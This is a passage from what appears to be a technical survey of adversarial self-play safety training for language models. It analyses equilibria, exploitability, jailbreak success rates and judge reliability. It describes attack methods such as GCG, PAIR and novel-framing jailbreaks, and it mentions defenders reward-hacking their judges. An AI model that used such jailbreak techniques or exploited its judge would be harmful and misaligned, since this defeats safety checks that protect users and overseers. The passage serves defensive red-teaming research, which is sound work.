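Step 4 of the proof changes the defender while keeping the attacker fixed. Self-RedTeam can't easily do this because both roles share the same parameters. Its training adds the two roles' gradients, and the sum can be zero even when neither gradient is zero.

For example, let the defender's score be a + d, where the attacker wants to lower a and the defender wants to raise d. If both roles must share a single number θ for a and d, their updates to θ cancel. Training then leaves θ wherever it started, even though each role would gain by changing its own number alone. *MAGIC* describes such gradient conflicts as an inevitable result of sharing parameters. In a large model, the instructions for each role can separate the two behaviours, so the conflict may be only partial.

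Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly to save memory, so that more researchers could use the method. They also argue that a model that attacks itself will find its own blind spots, while one trained against an outside attacker may overfit to that attacker. They normalise the rewards for each role separately, which they found important for learning from opposite signals.

Paulus and colleagues object that sharing parameters between attacker and defender can entangle their objectives and lead the attacker to refuse to attack. They add that any model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues saw refusals from attackers based on Llama 3.1, about a quarter of the time for one model, but almost none from attackers based on Qwen 2.5. When the attacker refuses, the defender can look safe and training may seem to have reached an equilibrium.

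### Extra rewards as constraints

Self-RedTeam rewards both roles for formatting their private reasoning and answer correctly. It also rewards the attacker for keeping harmful seeds harmful and benign seeds benign. With these terms, the payoffs are no longer exactly opposed. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that the terms act as constraints on which strategies each player may use. The payoffs are still opposed among the remaining strategies, so they say the theorem applies "verbatim".

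The proof needs some changes to establish this. Step 3 relies on a defender that refuses everything, which violates the appendix's constraint against refusing benign requests. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones harmlessly, but it would then have to assume that the permitted defenders include one that does this.

Step 1 has a similar problem, because its attacker sends x₀ for every seed, while a permitted attacker has to keep benign seeds benign. The argument still works for one seed at a time, but it then covers only prompts that are permitted rewrites of some training seed, rather than "any prompt". Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe the constrained guarantee as safety against any permitted attacker.

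In practice, the extra terms are finite penalties. Liu and colleagues note that large enough penalties would give nearly the same equilibrium as strict constraints. But suppose that by sending x₀ the attacker would gain 1 point for drawing an unsafe response and lose 1.2 points for changing the meaning of the seed. If every other prompt scores zero, the attacker never sends x₀, and a real adversary, who faces no such penalty, can still use it to draw the unsafe response.

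As evidence that their penalties are large enough, Liu and colleagues point out that the defender's responses became almost entirely harmless during training. They measured this on the prompts their attacker sent, so it provides little evidence about how the defender would respond to prompts that the penalties discouraged.

### An unsafe defender in equilibrium

Suppose there are two prompts, and the attacker's surrogate score always favours the first.

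| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's score, whatever the response** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defender's score for a refusal** | 0 | 0 |
| **Defender's score for an unsafe response** | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends prompt 1, and the defender refuses prompt 1 but responds unsafely to prompt 2. The attacker would lose a point by switching to prompt 2. The defender already does as well as it can on prompt 1, and its response to prompt 2 doesn't affect its score because the attacker never sends that prompt. Neither side gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but a real adversary could send prompt 2 and get an unsafe response every time.

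The proof fails at step 2. An attacker that always sent prompt 2 would hold the defender's score to −1, but A\*'s objective doesn't include the defender's score, so it doesn't switch. If the payoffs were opposed, the attacker would switch to prompt 2 and the defender would have to fix its response.

The same game has another equilibrium in which the defender refuses both prompts. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not favour either one. Training on prompt 1 might make the model refuse prompt 2 as well, or it might leave the unsafe response unchanged.

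The theorem still holds when the payoffs are not exactly opposed, provided that every unsafe response gives the attacker a higher score than every safe response, whatever the prompts. If the defender were unsafe on x₀, the attacker would then send only prompts that draw unsafe responses, and the defender would gain by refusing them. The condition is met if the attacker's score is always within ε of the negative of the defender's, with ε below ½, because unsafe responses then score above ½ for the attacker and safe ones score below ½.

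The two-prompt game violates the condition because the attacker scores higher for a refusal on prompt 1 than for an unsafe response on prompt 2. A judge that badly overrates one kind of harmless response can also cause this violation.

### Defenders that sample their responses

Language models usually choose their responses partly at random. For such a defender, *MAGIC* points out, the proof of Self-RedTeam's theorem shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero.

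A defender can still give unsafe responses at equilibrium. Suppose the payoffs are exactly opposed and there are two prompts. On prompt 1, the defender's best possible response is to refuse, which scores 0. On prompt 2, a helpful and safe response scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1. The defender refuses prompt 1 and responds to prompt 2 safely 60% of the time and unsafely 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2 on prompt 2. The attacker therefore sends prompt 1, where the defender can't score above 0. This is an equilibrium, but someone who sent prompt 2 ten times would have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one unsafe response.

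More generally, if safe responses to a prompt score v, the average stays at or above zero as long as the probability of an unsafe response is at most v/(1 + v). This limit is one half when v is 1 and zero when v is 0. Unsafe responses can therefore persist only on prompts where safe ones score above zero.

A defender that refuses everything would also be in equilibrium in this game, since the attacker can't push its score below 0 on any prompt. Researchers quoted in NeuronFeed's *researchers expose critical flaws in ai safety self play training methods* similarly say that self-play can reach equilibria in which the defender always refuses.

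The scores in the earlier table rule out both kinds of equilibrium, because the defender can get 1.5 on every prompt by refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones harmlessly. If its average on any prompt fell below 1.5, the attacker would switch to that prompt. But one difficult prompt is enough to make these equilibria possible again. If the defender can average only 1 on some prompt, the attacker can keep using that prompt even if the defender answers other harmful requests harmfully up to one time in six.

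### Subgame perfection in MAGIC

Each prompt starts a smaller game, or subgame, in which only the defender still has to move. A **subgame perfect equilibrium** requires the defender to give a best response in every subgame, including those that follow prompts the attacker never chooses. The attacker chooses prompts to maximise its own reward, knowing how the defender will respond.

*MAGIC* proves that at such an equilibrium, every response that the defender gives with positive probability scores at least zero. The proof assumes that every prompt has a refusal or other safe response that scores at least zero, and that some response achieves the highest possible score:

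1. The defender's average score on a prompt can't exceed the score of the best single response, and a best-responding defender reaches that score.
2. If it sometimes gave a worse response, its average would be lower. Every response it gives therefore has the highest possible score.
3. That score is at least as high as the refusal's, so it is at least zero.

This rules out the unsafe defender in the two-prompt game, because its response to prompt 2 is not a best response. It also rules out the defender that responds unsafely 40% of the time.

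The proof of MAGIC's theorem does not use the attacker's reward. It would also work for an attacker that maximised the length of its prompts, because the definition of the equilibrium already requires the defender to behave well on every prompt. MAGIC's theorem reaches a stronger conclusion than Self-RedTeam's because it starts from this stronger assumption.

Training doesn't enforce that assumption. MAGIC alternates between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. The defender is trained to raise its average score on the prompts that the current attacker writes, so prompts that the attacker never writes don't count. Its training therefore aims at a best response to the attacker's mixture of prompts, which is all that a Nash equilibrium requires of the defender.

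*MAGIC* acknowledges that computing an exact subgame perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. Its defender may still behave well on new prompts, because protection against one attack can extend to similar ones, but the theorem does not support this.

### Gibberish and swapped goals

Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is inherently not a zero-sum game. In AdvGame, the defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. A judge compares two of the defender's responses and picks the one that better serves this goal. Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at scoring them accurately.

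If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. One of the judge's templates gives the same low range, 0 to 2 out of 10, to unreadable responses and to responses that fully answer a harmful request. An attacker trained only to lower this score would be rewarded about equally for either, and gibberish may be easier to cause. Paulus and colleagues say that training would then fail to get close to the equilibrium and that the defender would not be robust.

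The proposed solution gives the attacker the defender's goals with the two kinds of seed swapped, so the attacker's goal is for the defender to comply on harmful seeds and deflect on benign ones.

| Response to a harmful request | Deflection (the defender's goal) | Compliance (the attacker's goal) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe information on a related subject** | High | Low |
| **Gibberish** | Low | Low |
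| **Harmful answer** | Low | High |

The swap would be easy to exploit if the attacker could change the request's meaning. Given a benign seed, it could send a harmful request and win when the defender rightly deflected. A separate judge therefore checks that each rewrite keeps the seed's meaning. An unfaithful rewrite always loses to a faithful one, and the defender learns nothing from the unfaithful one. MAGIC's reward has no such check, and its formula scores a refusal as right or wrong based on the seed. Taken literally, the formula penalises a defender for refusing a harmful prompt written from a benign seed.

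The gibberish argument applies less strongly to Self-RedTeam, whose judge labels harm and refusal instead of deflection. If the judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, gibberish in reply to a harmful request scores 0.5 with the weights in the earlier table. The attacker gains 1 point compared with a refusal, but it would gain 3 from a harmful answer.

Gibberish in reply to a benign request would score the full 1.5, so neither player would have a reason to avoid it. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's rewards alone can make a model worse at ordinary conversation. To counter this, they can also train it on helpful answers from the original model.

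### Why AdvGame's ideal defender does not depend on the attacker

Paulus and colleagues analyse an idealised defender that can store a separate set of response probabilities for every combination of seed and prompt. Write c for the seed's class (harmful or benign), s for the seed and x for the prompt. The defender's objective is a sum over all combinations, in which each term is

(how often the combination occurs) × (average reward − β × distance from the starting model).

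The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how much it counts. The attacker affects only how often each combination occurs. Since the defender can adjust each set of probabilities separately, these frequencies don't change the best choice for any of them. The solution is

D\*(y | c, s, x) ∝ D_ref(y | x) × exp( R(c, s, x, y)/β ),

where D_ref is the starting model and R is the defender's reward. The attacker doesn't appear in this formula. Giving it the negative of the defender's reward, the swapped goals or any other reward would leave the ideal defender unchanged.

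This works only if every combination occurs with positive probability, because any response to a combination that never occurs is consistent with equilibrium. AdvGame's attacker meets this condition for faithful rewrites, because its objective also penalizes straying from its starting model, and a language model normally gives every string at least a tiny probability. The penalty therefore provides part of the guarantee that subgame perfection provides by definition.

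The solution isn't perfectly safe, since the penalty on the defender keeps some probability on every response the starting model might give. If the judge prefers a safe response to an unsafe one with probability p, the odds in favour of the safe one grow by a factor of

[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

AdvGame sets β to 0.1. If the starting model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response and the judge prefers the safe one 90% of the time, the probability of the unsafe one falls to almost zero. If the judge prefers the safe one only 60% of the time, the safe response becomes about 58 times as likely as the unsafe one, which keeps a probability of 1.7%. If the judge prefers the unsafe response, that response becomes more likely.

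#### How the dependence returns

A real defender sees only the prompt. Paulus and colleagues note that it has to infer the seed and its class from the prompt, and the right inference depends on how the attacker writes. For example, a question about opening a lock without its key might come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their own house. If half of all seeds are harmful, and the attacker sends this question for 30% of harmful seeds and 10% of benign ones, the question comes from a harmful seed three times out of four. A defender that weighs both kinds of mistake equally should then deflect. If the attacker reverses the percentages, the defender should help.

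Limited capacity has a similar effect. A real model can't store separate probabilities for every prompt, so improving its response to one may worsen its response to another, and the best compromise depends on how often each prompt occurs. The developer who divided one unit of protection between leaks and insults faced this problem, and her choice depended on the attacker's payoffs. If she'd had enough protection to block both completely, she could have ignored those payoffs.

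Limited data would matter even for a model with unlimited capacity. AdvGame uses 32 seeds in each batch, two rewrites of each seed and at most 1,000 steps, so its defender trains on at most 64,000 rewrites. A prompt with a probability of one in a trillion is included in the formula but will almost certainly never appear in training.

The experiments fit this account. Paulus and colleagues found that the defender ended up less safe when they kept the attacker fixed, although a fixed attacker would make no difference to the ideal defender. They also suggest that their Llama defender refused more benign requests because its attacker was too weak to write enough difficult ones.

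### The case for and against opposed rewards

The best argument for opposed rewards is that the resulting guarantee holds whatever a real adversary wants. At a zero-sum equilibrium,

V(A, D\*) ≥ V(A\*, D\*) for every attacker A,

because A\* already holds the defender's score as low as any attacker can. A thief, a vandal and a bored teenager all face the same limit. Without opposed rewards, the equilibrium gives no such limit in general. In the two-prompt game, the defender scores 0 in training and −1 against an adversary that sends prompt 2.

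However, the guarantee covers only the score the two sides compete over. If that score treats gibberish and instructions for a weapon as equally bad, an attacker that finds plenty of gibberish scores well. An exact equilibrium would have neither, but a training run with limited time may spend most of it on gibberish. Paulus and colleagues' argument is therefore about what training finds on the way to an equilibrium, and it doesn't contradict Theorem 1.

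Swapping the goals also preserves much of the guarantee, if we ignore the penalties for straying from the starting models and assume that every faithful rewrite of a harmful seed has a best deflection that reveals nothing harmful. A best-responding defender deflects the prompts that the attacker sends, so the attacker gets no compliance. If any other faithful rewrite drew a harmful answer, the attacker would switch to it, so at an equilibrium no faithful rewrite draws a harmful answer every time. If even the best deflection of some prompt reveals a little harmful information, responses to other prompts may reveal as much.

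The swapped attacker is not rewarded for eliciting gibberish, so the defender can still produce it on prompts the attacker never sends. A developer mainly concerned about harmful instructions may accept this, but it is a bigger problem for someone whose model runs a service that an adversary would like to disrupt.

None of this shows which reward works better in practice. AdvGame produced safer defenders than Self-RedTeam on most tests, but it also uses separate models, compares responses in pairs, and generates its training data with averaged versions of both models. Paulus and colleagues' ablations vary several of these choices, but none compares swapped goals with a negated reward while keeping everything else the same.

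## Measuring how exploitable a trained defender remains

Training seldom reaches an exact equilibrium, so a developer who has finished it still needs to know how much worse her defender is than the best one she could have built. This difference is the defender's **exploitability**:

exploitability(D) = max_a H(a, D) − min_{D′} max_a H(a, D′).

Here max_a H(a, D) is the most harm that any attack on D can do, and D′ ranges over the defenders she could have trained instead. These alternatives must be as helpful as D, which rules out a model that refuses everything.

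Exploitability describes a defender, while the shortfall describes the attacker that tests it. In the two-family example, the defender trained against the surrogate has an exploitability of 3.2. The surrogate attacker settles on insults and reports a harm of 0.8 when a leak would do 4.8, so its shortfall is 4.0. A perfect attacker would have no shortfall, but the defender would be just as exploitable. One equation connects the two:

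exploitability = harm found + shortfall − best achievable worst case = 0.8 + 4.0 − 1.6 = 3.2.

With a real model, the developer sees only the harm found.

### Why a set of attackers gives only a lower bound

An evaluator can run several attackers against the defender and record the most harm that any of them does. The true worst case is at least this high, because it covers all possible attacks, including the ones tested. Adding another attacker can raise the figure or leave it unchanged.

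Failed attacks are much weaker evidence of how exploitable a defender is than successful ones. If an attacker fails on all 320 requests in a benchmark, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar requests. A different attacker might still succeed on most of them, as happened with the published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

If the judge flags harmless responses as harmful, the recorded harm is no longer even a lower bound on the true worst case, since it could be too high or too low. The developer can restore the lower bound by having people read the flagged responses and counting only the ones they confirm are harmful.

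She also doesn't know the best achievable worst case. That value cancels out when she compares two equally helpful defenders, but she is then comparing two lower bounds. These can rank the defenders in the wrong order, as in the two-family example.

### Growing a population of attackers

Ma and colleagues estimate exploitability during training. They call their model of the contest the Red Teaming Game and define exploitability for a pair of players, as the amount the attacker could gain by switching to its best response plus the amount the defender could gain by switching to its own. Write U(A, D) for the attacker's average payoff and v for its payoff at equilibrium. Because the game is zero-sum, the total is

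[max_{A′} U(A′, D) − v] + [v − min_{D′} U(A, D′)].

The left bracket is the defender's exploitability, with the attacker's payoff in place of H. The right bracket measures how far the attacker is from its best strategy. Neither can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the left bracket.

Nobody can search all possible language models for a best response, so Ma and colleagues train one:

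1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Train a new attacker against a random mixture of the existing defenders, with a bonus for attacks that differ in meaning from those of earlier attackers. Train a new defender against the attackers in a similar way.
3. Add both to the population, play the missing matches between attackers and defenders, and record the average payoffs in a table.
4. Solve the table as a small game, which gives a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders. Return to step 2.

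The margin by which a new attacker beats the current mixture estimates the left bracket. This estimate is also a lower bound, because training may stop improving the attacker before it finds the best response. The new attacker has to come from outside the population, because after Step 4 no model in the table can gain by deviating. Testing only with attackers from the population would therefore make any defender look unexploitable, even if those attackers were weak.

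Keeping the old attackers prevents a defender from becoming vulnerable again to tricks it once resisted. Ma and colleagues argue for training against a population because red teaming has a "spinning top" structure, in which many strategies of middling strength beat one another in cycles. They also prove that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium if the diversity bonus fades over time.

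In their experiments, every player was a model with three billion parameters, and another model of that size, trained on human safety preferences, scored toxicity. That score served as both the payoff and the evaluation metric. In the two-family example, suppose both sides play for the judge's score. The defender covers leaks with probability 0.4, the attacker attempts them 60% of the time, and neither can gain by switching. This formula then gives an exploitability of zero, although exploitability measured by harm is 3.2.

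### Four experiments in joint training

The Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO papers report attack success rates instead. AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in June 2026, alternates between training its attacker and its defender, ten steps at a time. It uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

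| | Defenders | Training budget | Training judge | Test judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-RedTeam** | Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B), Llama 3.1 8B with and without its original safety training | 26,000 seeds, plus 30,000 example answers | WildGuard | WildGuard for fixed prompts, HarmBench's classifier or GPT-4o for adaptive attacks |
| **AdvGame** | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | At most 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 GPUs | Qwen2.5 32B or Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o for fixed prompts, HarmBench's judge for adaptive attacks |
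| **MAGIC** | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B), Llama 3.1 8B | 30,000 seeds, 200 steps, four GPUs per role | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard for fixed prompts (WildGuard for Llama), GPT-4o for adaptive attacks |
| **AdvGRPO** | Qwen2.5 7B | At most 500 steps on four GPUs | GPT-4.1 | Each benchmark's recommended classifier |

"7B" means seven billion parameters. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are classifiers built to detect unsafe text.

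#### Attacks from outside the training game

Paulus and colleagues tested their defender against AdvGame's attacker and three others: PAIR, TAP and GCG. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly in response to the defender's answers. TAP explores several chains of rewrites and drops the least promising. GCG adds text that usually looks like gibberish. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench test requests on which each attack succeeded against versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

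| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| **Self-RedTeam** | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| **AdvGame** | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

AdvGame training greatly reduced the success of the three attacks that use natural language. GCG still succeeded more than twice as often as AdvGame's own attacker, and about as often as it did against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues left attacks like GCG out of training because a separate filter can detect text that no person would write. A developer who relied on AdvGame's attacker to test the model without a filter would have underestimated its vulnerability by at least 14 percentage points, provided the judge was right about GCG's successes.

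Even 25.3% may be too low. The table doesn't show which requests each attack broke, so the share broken by at least one of the four attacks could be anywhere from 25.3% to 53.8%.

The 11.3% could also be too high. AdvGame's attacker gets ten tries at each request, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless responses, independently each time, could produce the whole figure.

AdvGame's Llama defender also remained vulnerable to DAN, a benchmark of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Its failure rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, while a similar Llama model with circuit breakers failed on 1.0%. Such comparisons give some idea of the best achievable worst-case performance, though the model with circuit breakers was also less helpful, answering 48% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 70% for AdvGame's defender.

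Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, and its defenders did poorly against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns. Liu and colleagues found that training lowered X-Teaming's success rate from 88% to 80% for the 7B Qwen model and from 76% to 66% for the 14B one. Training reduced PAIR's success rate on the same two models by 39% and 51% in relative terms.

MAGIC's results show why the attacker a defender trained against is a poor choice for testing it. Against an untrained Qwen2.5 7B, MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 58.0% of 600 requests with one rewrite each, compared with 37.3% for an attacker without special training. Against MAGIC's own defender, MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 9.0% and the ordinary attacker on 10.5%. MAGIC's attacker lost its advantage because the defender had learned to resist its style.

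*MAGIC* describes its attacker and defender as gradually settling into an equilibrium, because later attackers made little progress against later defenders. But AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects jailbreak strategies and reuses the ones that work, still succeeded against the trained 7B defender on 54.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 75.0% before training. GPT-4o guided this search and scored the results, so some successes may be false positives.

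Weak attacks can also make a defender look robust. In the same tests, GCG succeeded on 11.25% of requests against MAGIC's defender, while sending the plain requests succeeded on 13.44%. An attacker can always send the plain request, so this run of GCG, which had only 50 search steps, added little to the estimate of how exploitable the defender is. The GCG result doesn't show that MAGIC resists GCG better than AdvGame does.

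### What training the attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time and tested the resulting Qwen defenders on fixed sets of adversarial prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful response. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreaks modelled on ones that real users wrote.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
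| **Complete** | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| **Fixed attacker** | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| **Judge scores responses separately** | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| **No averaged models** | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker learned only to format its output correctly. Training the defender against it hardly changed the result on HarmBench but almost doubled the failures on WildJailbreak, so an attacker that improves during training seems to help the defender against unfamiliar attacks.

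The other two changes did more damage. When the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two, the reward on validation data was higher but the defender was less safe on every benchmark. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge. The benchmark results give this some support, but the higher reward doesn't, because each run used a different judge to compute it.

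The largest effect came from using the current models, rather than running averages of recent versions, to generate training data. This choice has more to do with the stability of the learning algorithm than with the game between attacker and defender. The effect reversed when Paulus and colleagues used GRPO, with averaging raising the failure rate on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen2.5 14B. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks, yet failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Self-play reduced this to 37.2% but made little difference on DAN, where the rates were 10.4% and 10.6%. Both defenders also trained on ordinary helpful answers. Without those answers, self-play lowered the WildJailbreak rate further, to 27.2%, but the model's score on a test of conversational quality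 fell from 38 to 21.

*MAGIC*'s ablation appears to point the other way, since its complete system was more vulnerable than the simpler versions.

| Version of MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| **Frozen attacker** | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| **No rewriting of requests** | 12.7% | 49.6% |

All of these prompts come from WildJailbreak. The complete system allowed more harm but refused fewer harmless prompts, so which version is less exploitable depends on how many harmless prompts the developer needs the model to answer. If she needs 95%, only the complete system qualifies, but if 90% is enough, the version with the frozen attacker is better on this test.

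AdvGame shows the same trade-off on Llama 3.1. GCG succeeded on only 9.4% of requests against a variant trained with GRPO, compared with 24.4% against the main version. But the variant answered 45.6% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the main version answered 69.9% and the original model 98.8%.

#### Stronger and more varied attackers

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, a larger attacker seemed to produce a safer defender. The defender failed on 85.9% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts before training, 31.7% after training against a 7B attacker, and 21.2% after training against a 14B attacker. It also became less helpful, answering 88.8% of harmless prompts instead of 95.6%.

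Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results vary considerably between runs. In a separate ablation with three runs per version, the complete method failed on an average of 21.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Starting from an attacker without prior training raised the average to 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

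AdvGRPO's attackers also became repetitive. In a test against GPT-4.1, the attacker almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording lowered its success rate from 83.9% to 73.4% and mostly changed superficial details of the story. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this narrowness may explain why their defenders still failed on about a quarter of DAN prompts. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because continuing risked overfitting the defender to a few tricks.

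Attackers may stay more varied when the defender is also training. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues report a loss of diversity with joint training too, so a changing defender isn't always enough.

### How independent the judges are

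Testing a defender with the same judge used in training may overstate its progress. *MAGIC* uses Qwen3Guard as the training reward and as the main test judge for its Qwen models. It also reports results with GPT-4o as the judge on the same 320 plain requests from HarmBench. The table compares the percentage that each judge marked as successful attacks.

| Defender | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
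| **Qwen2.5 7B, untrained** | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam** | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, MAGIC** | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B, untrained** | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B, Self-RedTeam** | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B, MAGIC** | 0.6 | 6.3 |

*MAGIC* supports its choice of judge by showing that Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o give similar rates of harmful responses for the untrained 7B model, but that model could not yet have overfit to either judge. After MAGIC training, the judges disagree. Qwen3Guard finds 6 harmful responses, a 92% reduction, while GPT-4o finds 43, a reduction of about half.

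Overfitting to Qwen3Guard probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap is at least as large for Self-RedTeam, which used WildGuard in training, and the judges' verdicts already differed on the untrained 14B model. The two columns also come from separate test programs with different settings. Training may have taught both defenders to give borderline answers that safety classifiers tend to pass but GPT-4o doesn't. Checking this would require reading the 43 responses.

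Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains are real:

- A Qwen defender trained with Qwen3Guard also did well when WildGuard tested it, failing on 44.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 86.4% before training.
- Attack success also fell when HarmBench's classifier or GPT-4o scored adaptive attacks.
- The defender improved on benchmarks whose requests come with predefined labels. This is weaker evidence, since a label can tell us that a request is harmful, but something still has to judge the response.

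The first two make it unlikely that the defender merely learned the quirks of one classifier, but they don't rule out blind spots that several judges share.

AdvGame's evaluation is more independent than MAGIC's main one. A Qwen or Llama model supplied the training signal, while GPT-4o scored responses to the fixed prompts, with instructions to look for harm rather than check whether the model refused. AdvGRPO also used different judges for training and testing, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested its defenders only on fixed prompts, which can't adapt to a new defence.

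Using independent judges doesn't make results comparable between studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defender with AdvGame using results copied from Paulus and colleagues, and both defenders fail on 4.7% of HarmBench prompts. But the untrained model fails on 18.8% of the prompts in one evaluation and 31.6% in the other, so the matching figures don't mean that the defenders are equally safe. PAIR's success rate against the 7B version of Self-RedTeam is 18.5% according to Liu and colleagues, 31.9% in *MAGIC* and 37.2% according to Paulus and colleagues. These differences are as large as many of the differences between rival defences.

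### Larger models and limited attackers

The defenders in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters and come from model families released in 2024. They answer questions in text and don't use tools, and apart from GCG, the attacks are mainly in natural language. The judges check for harmful content, but nobody measured how much damage the responses could do. The results are therefore better evidence about the training methods than about how exploitable current commercial models are.

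Outside testers have examined much stronger models for the *AI Security Leaderboard*. Their results are more relevant to released systems, but they too show only what particular attackers achieved. A jailbreak that worked on only half of the requests in an area also wouldn't have counted as universal.

For models this large, it may be more practical to measure exploitability for a given amount of effort. The definition at the start of this section allows an attacker unlimited tries, which few models could withstand. A developer could restrict the maximum to attacks that need at most B hours of expert work or B requests, and report how the harm rises with B. The times that Davies reported for breaking two kinds of safeguard are points on such curves. They are upper limits on the effort required, because a better attacker might need less.

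## Conditions for a well-posed red-team objective

Exploitability is hard to measure after training, so a developer should also check her objective before training starts. The failures described so far suggest eight conditions the objective should meet.

| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| **1. Harm refers to outcomes and has a threshold** | Judgement |
| **2. A high attacker score certifies real harm** | Theorem: Robey and colleagues' result on the negative margin |
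| **3. The defender minimises an upper bound on harm** | Theorem: if the bound is low, so is the harm |
| **4. Degenerate wins earn nothing** | Follows from condition 2 for gibberish, judgement for changed requests |
| **5. A solution exists and does not depend on favourable ties** | Theorem: Gan and colleagues' existence proof for robust equilibria |
| **6. Small errors in the attacker's payoffs cause small losses** | Theorem: the δ/Δ bound |
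| **7. The test judge is independent of the training judge** | Judgement, with support from experiments |
| **8. Needless refusals carry a cost** | Theorem that some cost is necessary (otherwise refusing everything is optimal), judgement about its size |

"Theorem" here means that a proof shows what the developer gains by meeting the condition. Testing is needed to find out whether a particular judge or model meets it.

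### What counts as harm

A precise definition of harm can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling a response undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Definitions that refer to a model's own rules have a less obvious problem. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which compares the main red-teaming datasets, notes that AdvBench defines harm as a violation of the model's safety constraints. Under that definition, a developer could reduce harm by deleting a rule.

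An outcome-based objective defines harm by what a response lets someone do that they couldn't have done without it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports criticism of jailbreak research for ignoring other ways to get the same content, such as a web search. If a search would turn up the same instructions, the response adds little harm, even if it looks alarming to a judge.

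The threshold determines when a defender is good enough to release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, calls on them to set criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers, and to describe the safeguards each tier requires. Developers cannot derive these levels mathematically, because they depend on how much risk people will accept.

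### Different standards for attacker and defender

Condition 2 requires that any attack scoring at least t does at least h in harm. A score that is always zero meets this condition trivially, so some of the worst attacks must also score above t. The negative margin meets both requirements for image classifiers. For language models, the nearest substitute is to have people read the results. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

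Condition 3 is harder to meet. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain that an upper bound on how badly a model can behave comes from a certificate, which is a proof covering every allowed input. Most certification methods already struggled with large image datasets, and language models are much bigger and accept far more varied inputs. Developers therefore have no proven upper bound to minimise and must use an approximation.

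One approximation is to use the same judge with a different threshold for each side. Suppose the judge estimates the probability that a response is harmful. The developer could reward the attacker only when this is above 90%, and penalise the defender whenever it is above 10%. At 50%, the defender would be penalised but the attacker would get no reward. If the judge's estimates are roughly right, the list of successful attacks will contain fewer false alarms and the defender will learn to avoid doubtful responses. But the defender may refuse more harmless requests, and the two sides' payoffs will no longer be exactly opposed.

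Opposed payoffs make conditions 5 and 6 easier to meet. In a zero-sum game, two attacks that are worth the same to the attacker also harm the defender equally, so it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks ties. Opposed payoffs also limit the effect of errors in the score. If the score is always within ε of the harm, the defender with the lowest worst-case score has an exploitability of at most 2ε, whatever the inducibility gap, by the same argument that limits an attacker's shortfall to 2ε. This bound doesn't help in the example of leaks and insults, where the judge underrates a successful leak by 4 units.

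### Changed requests and reused judges

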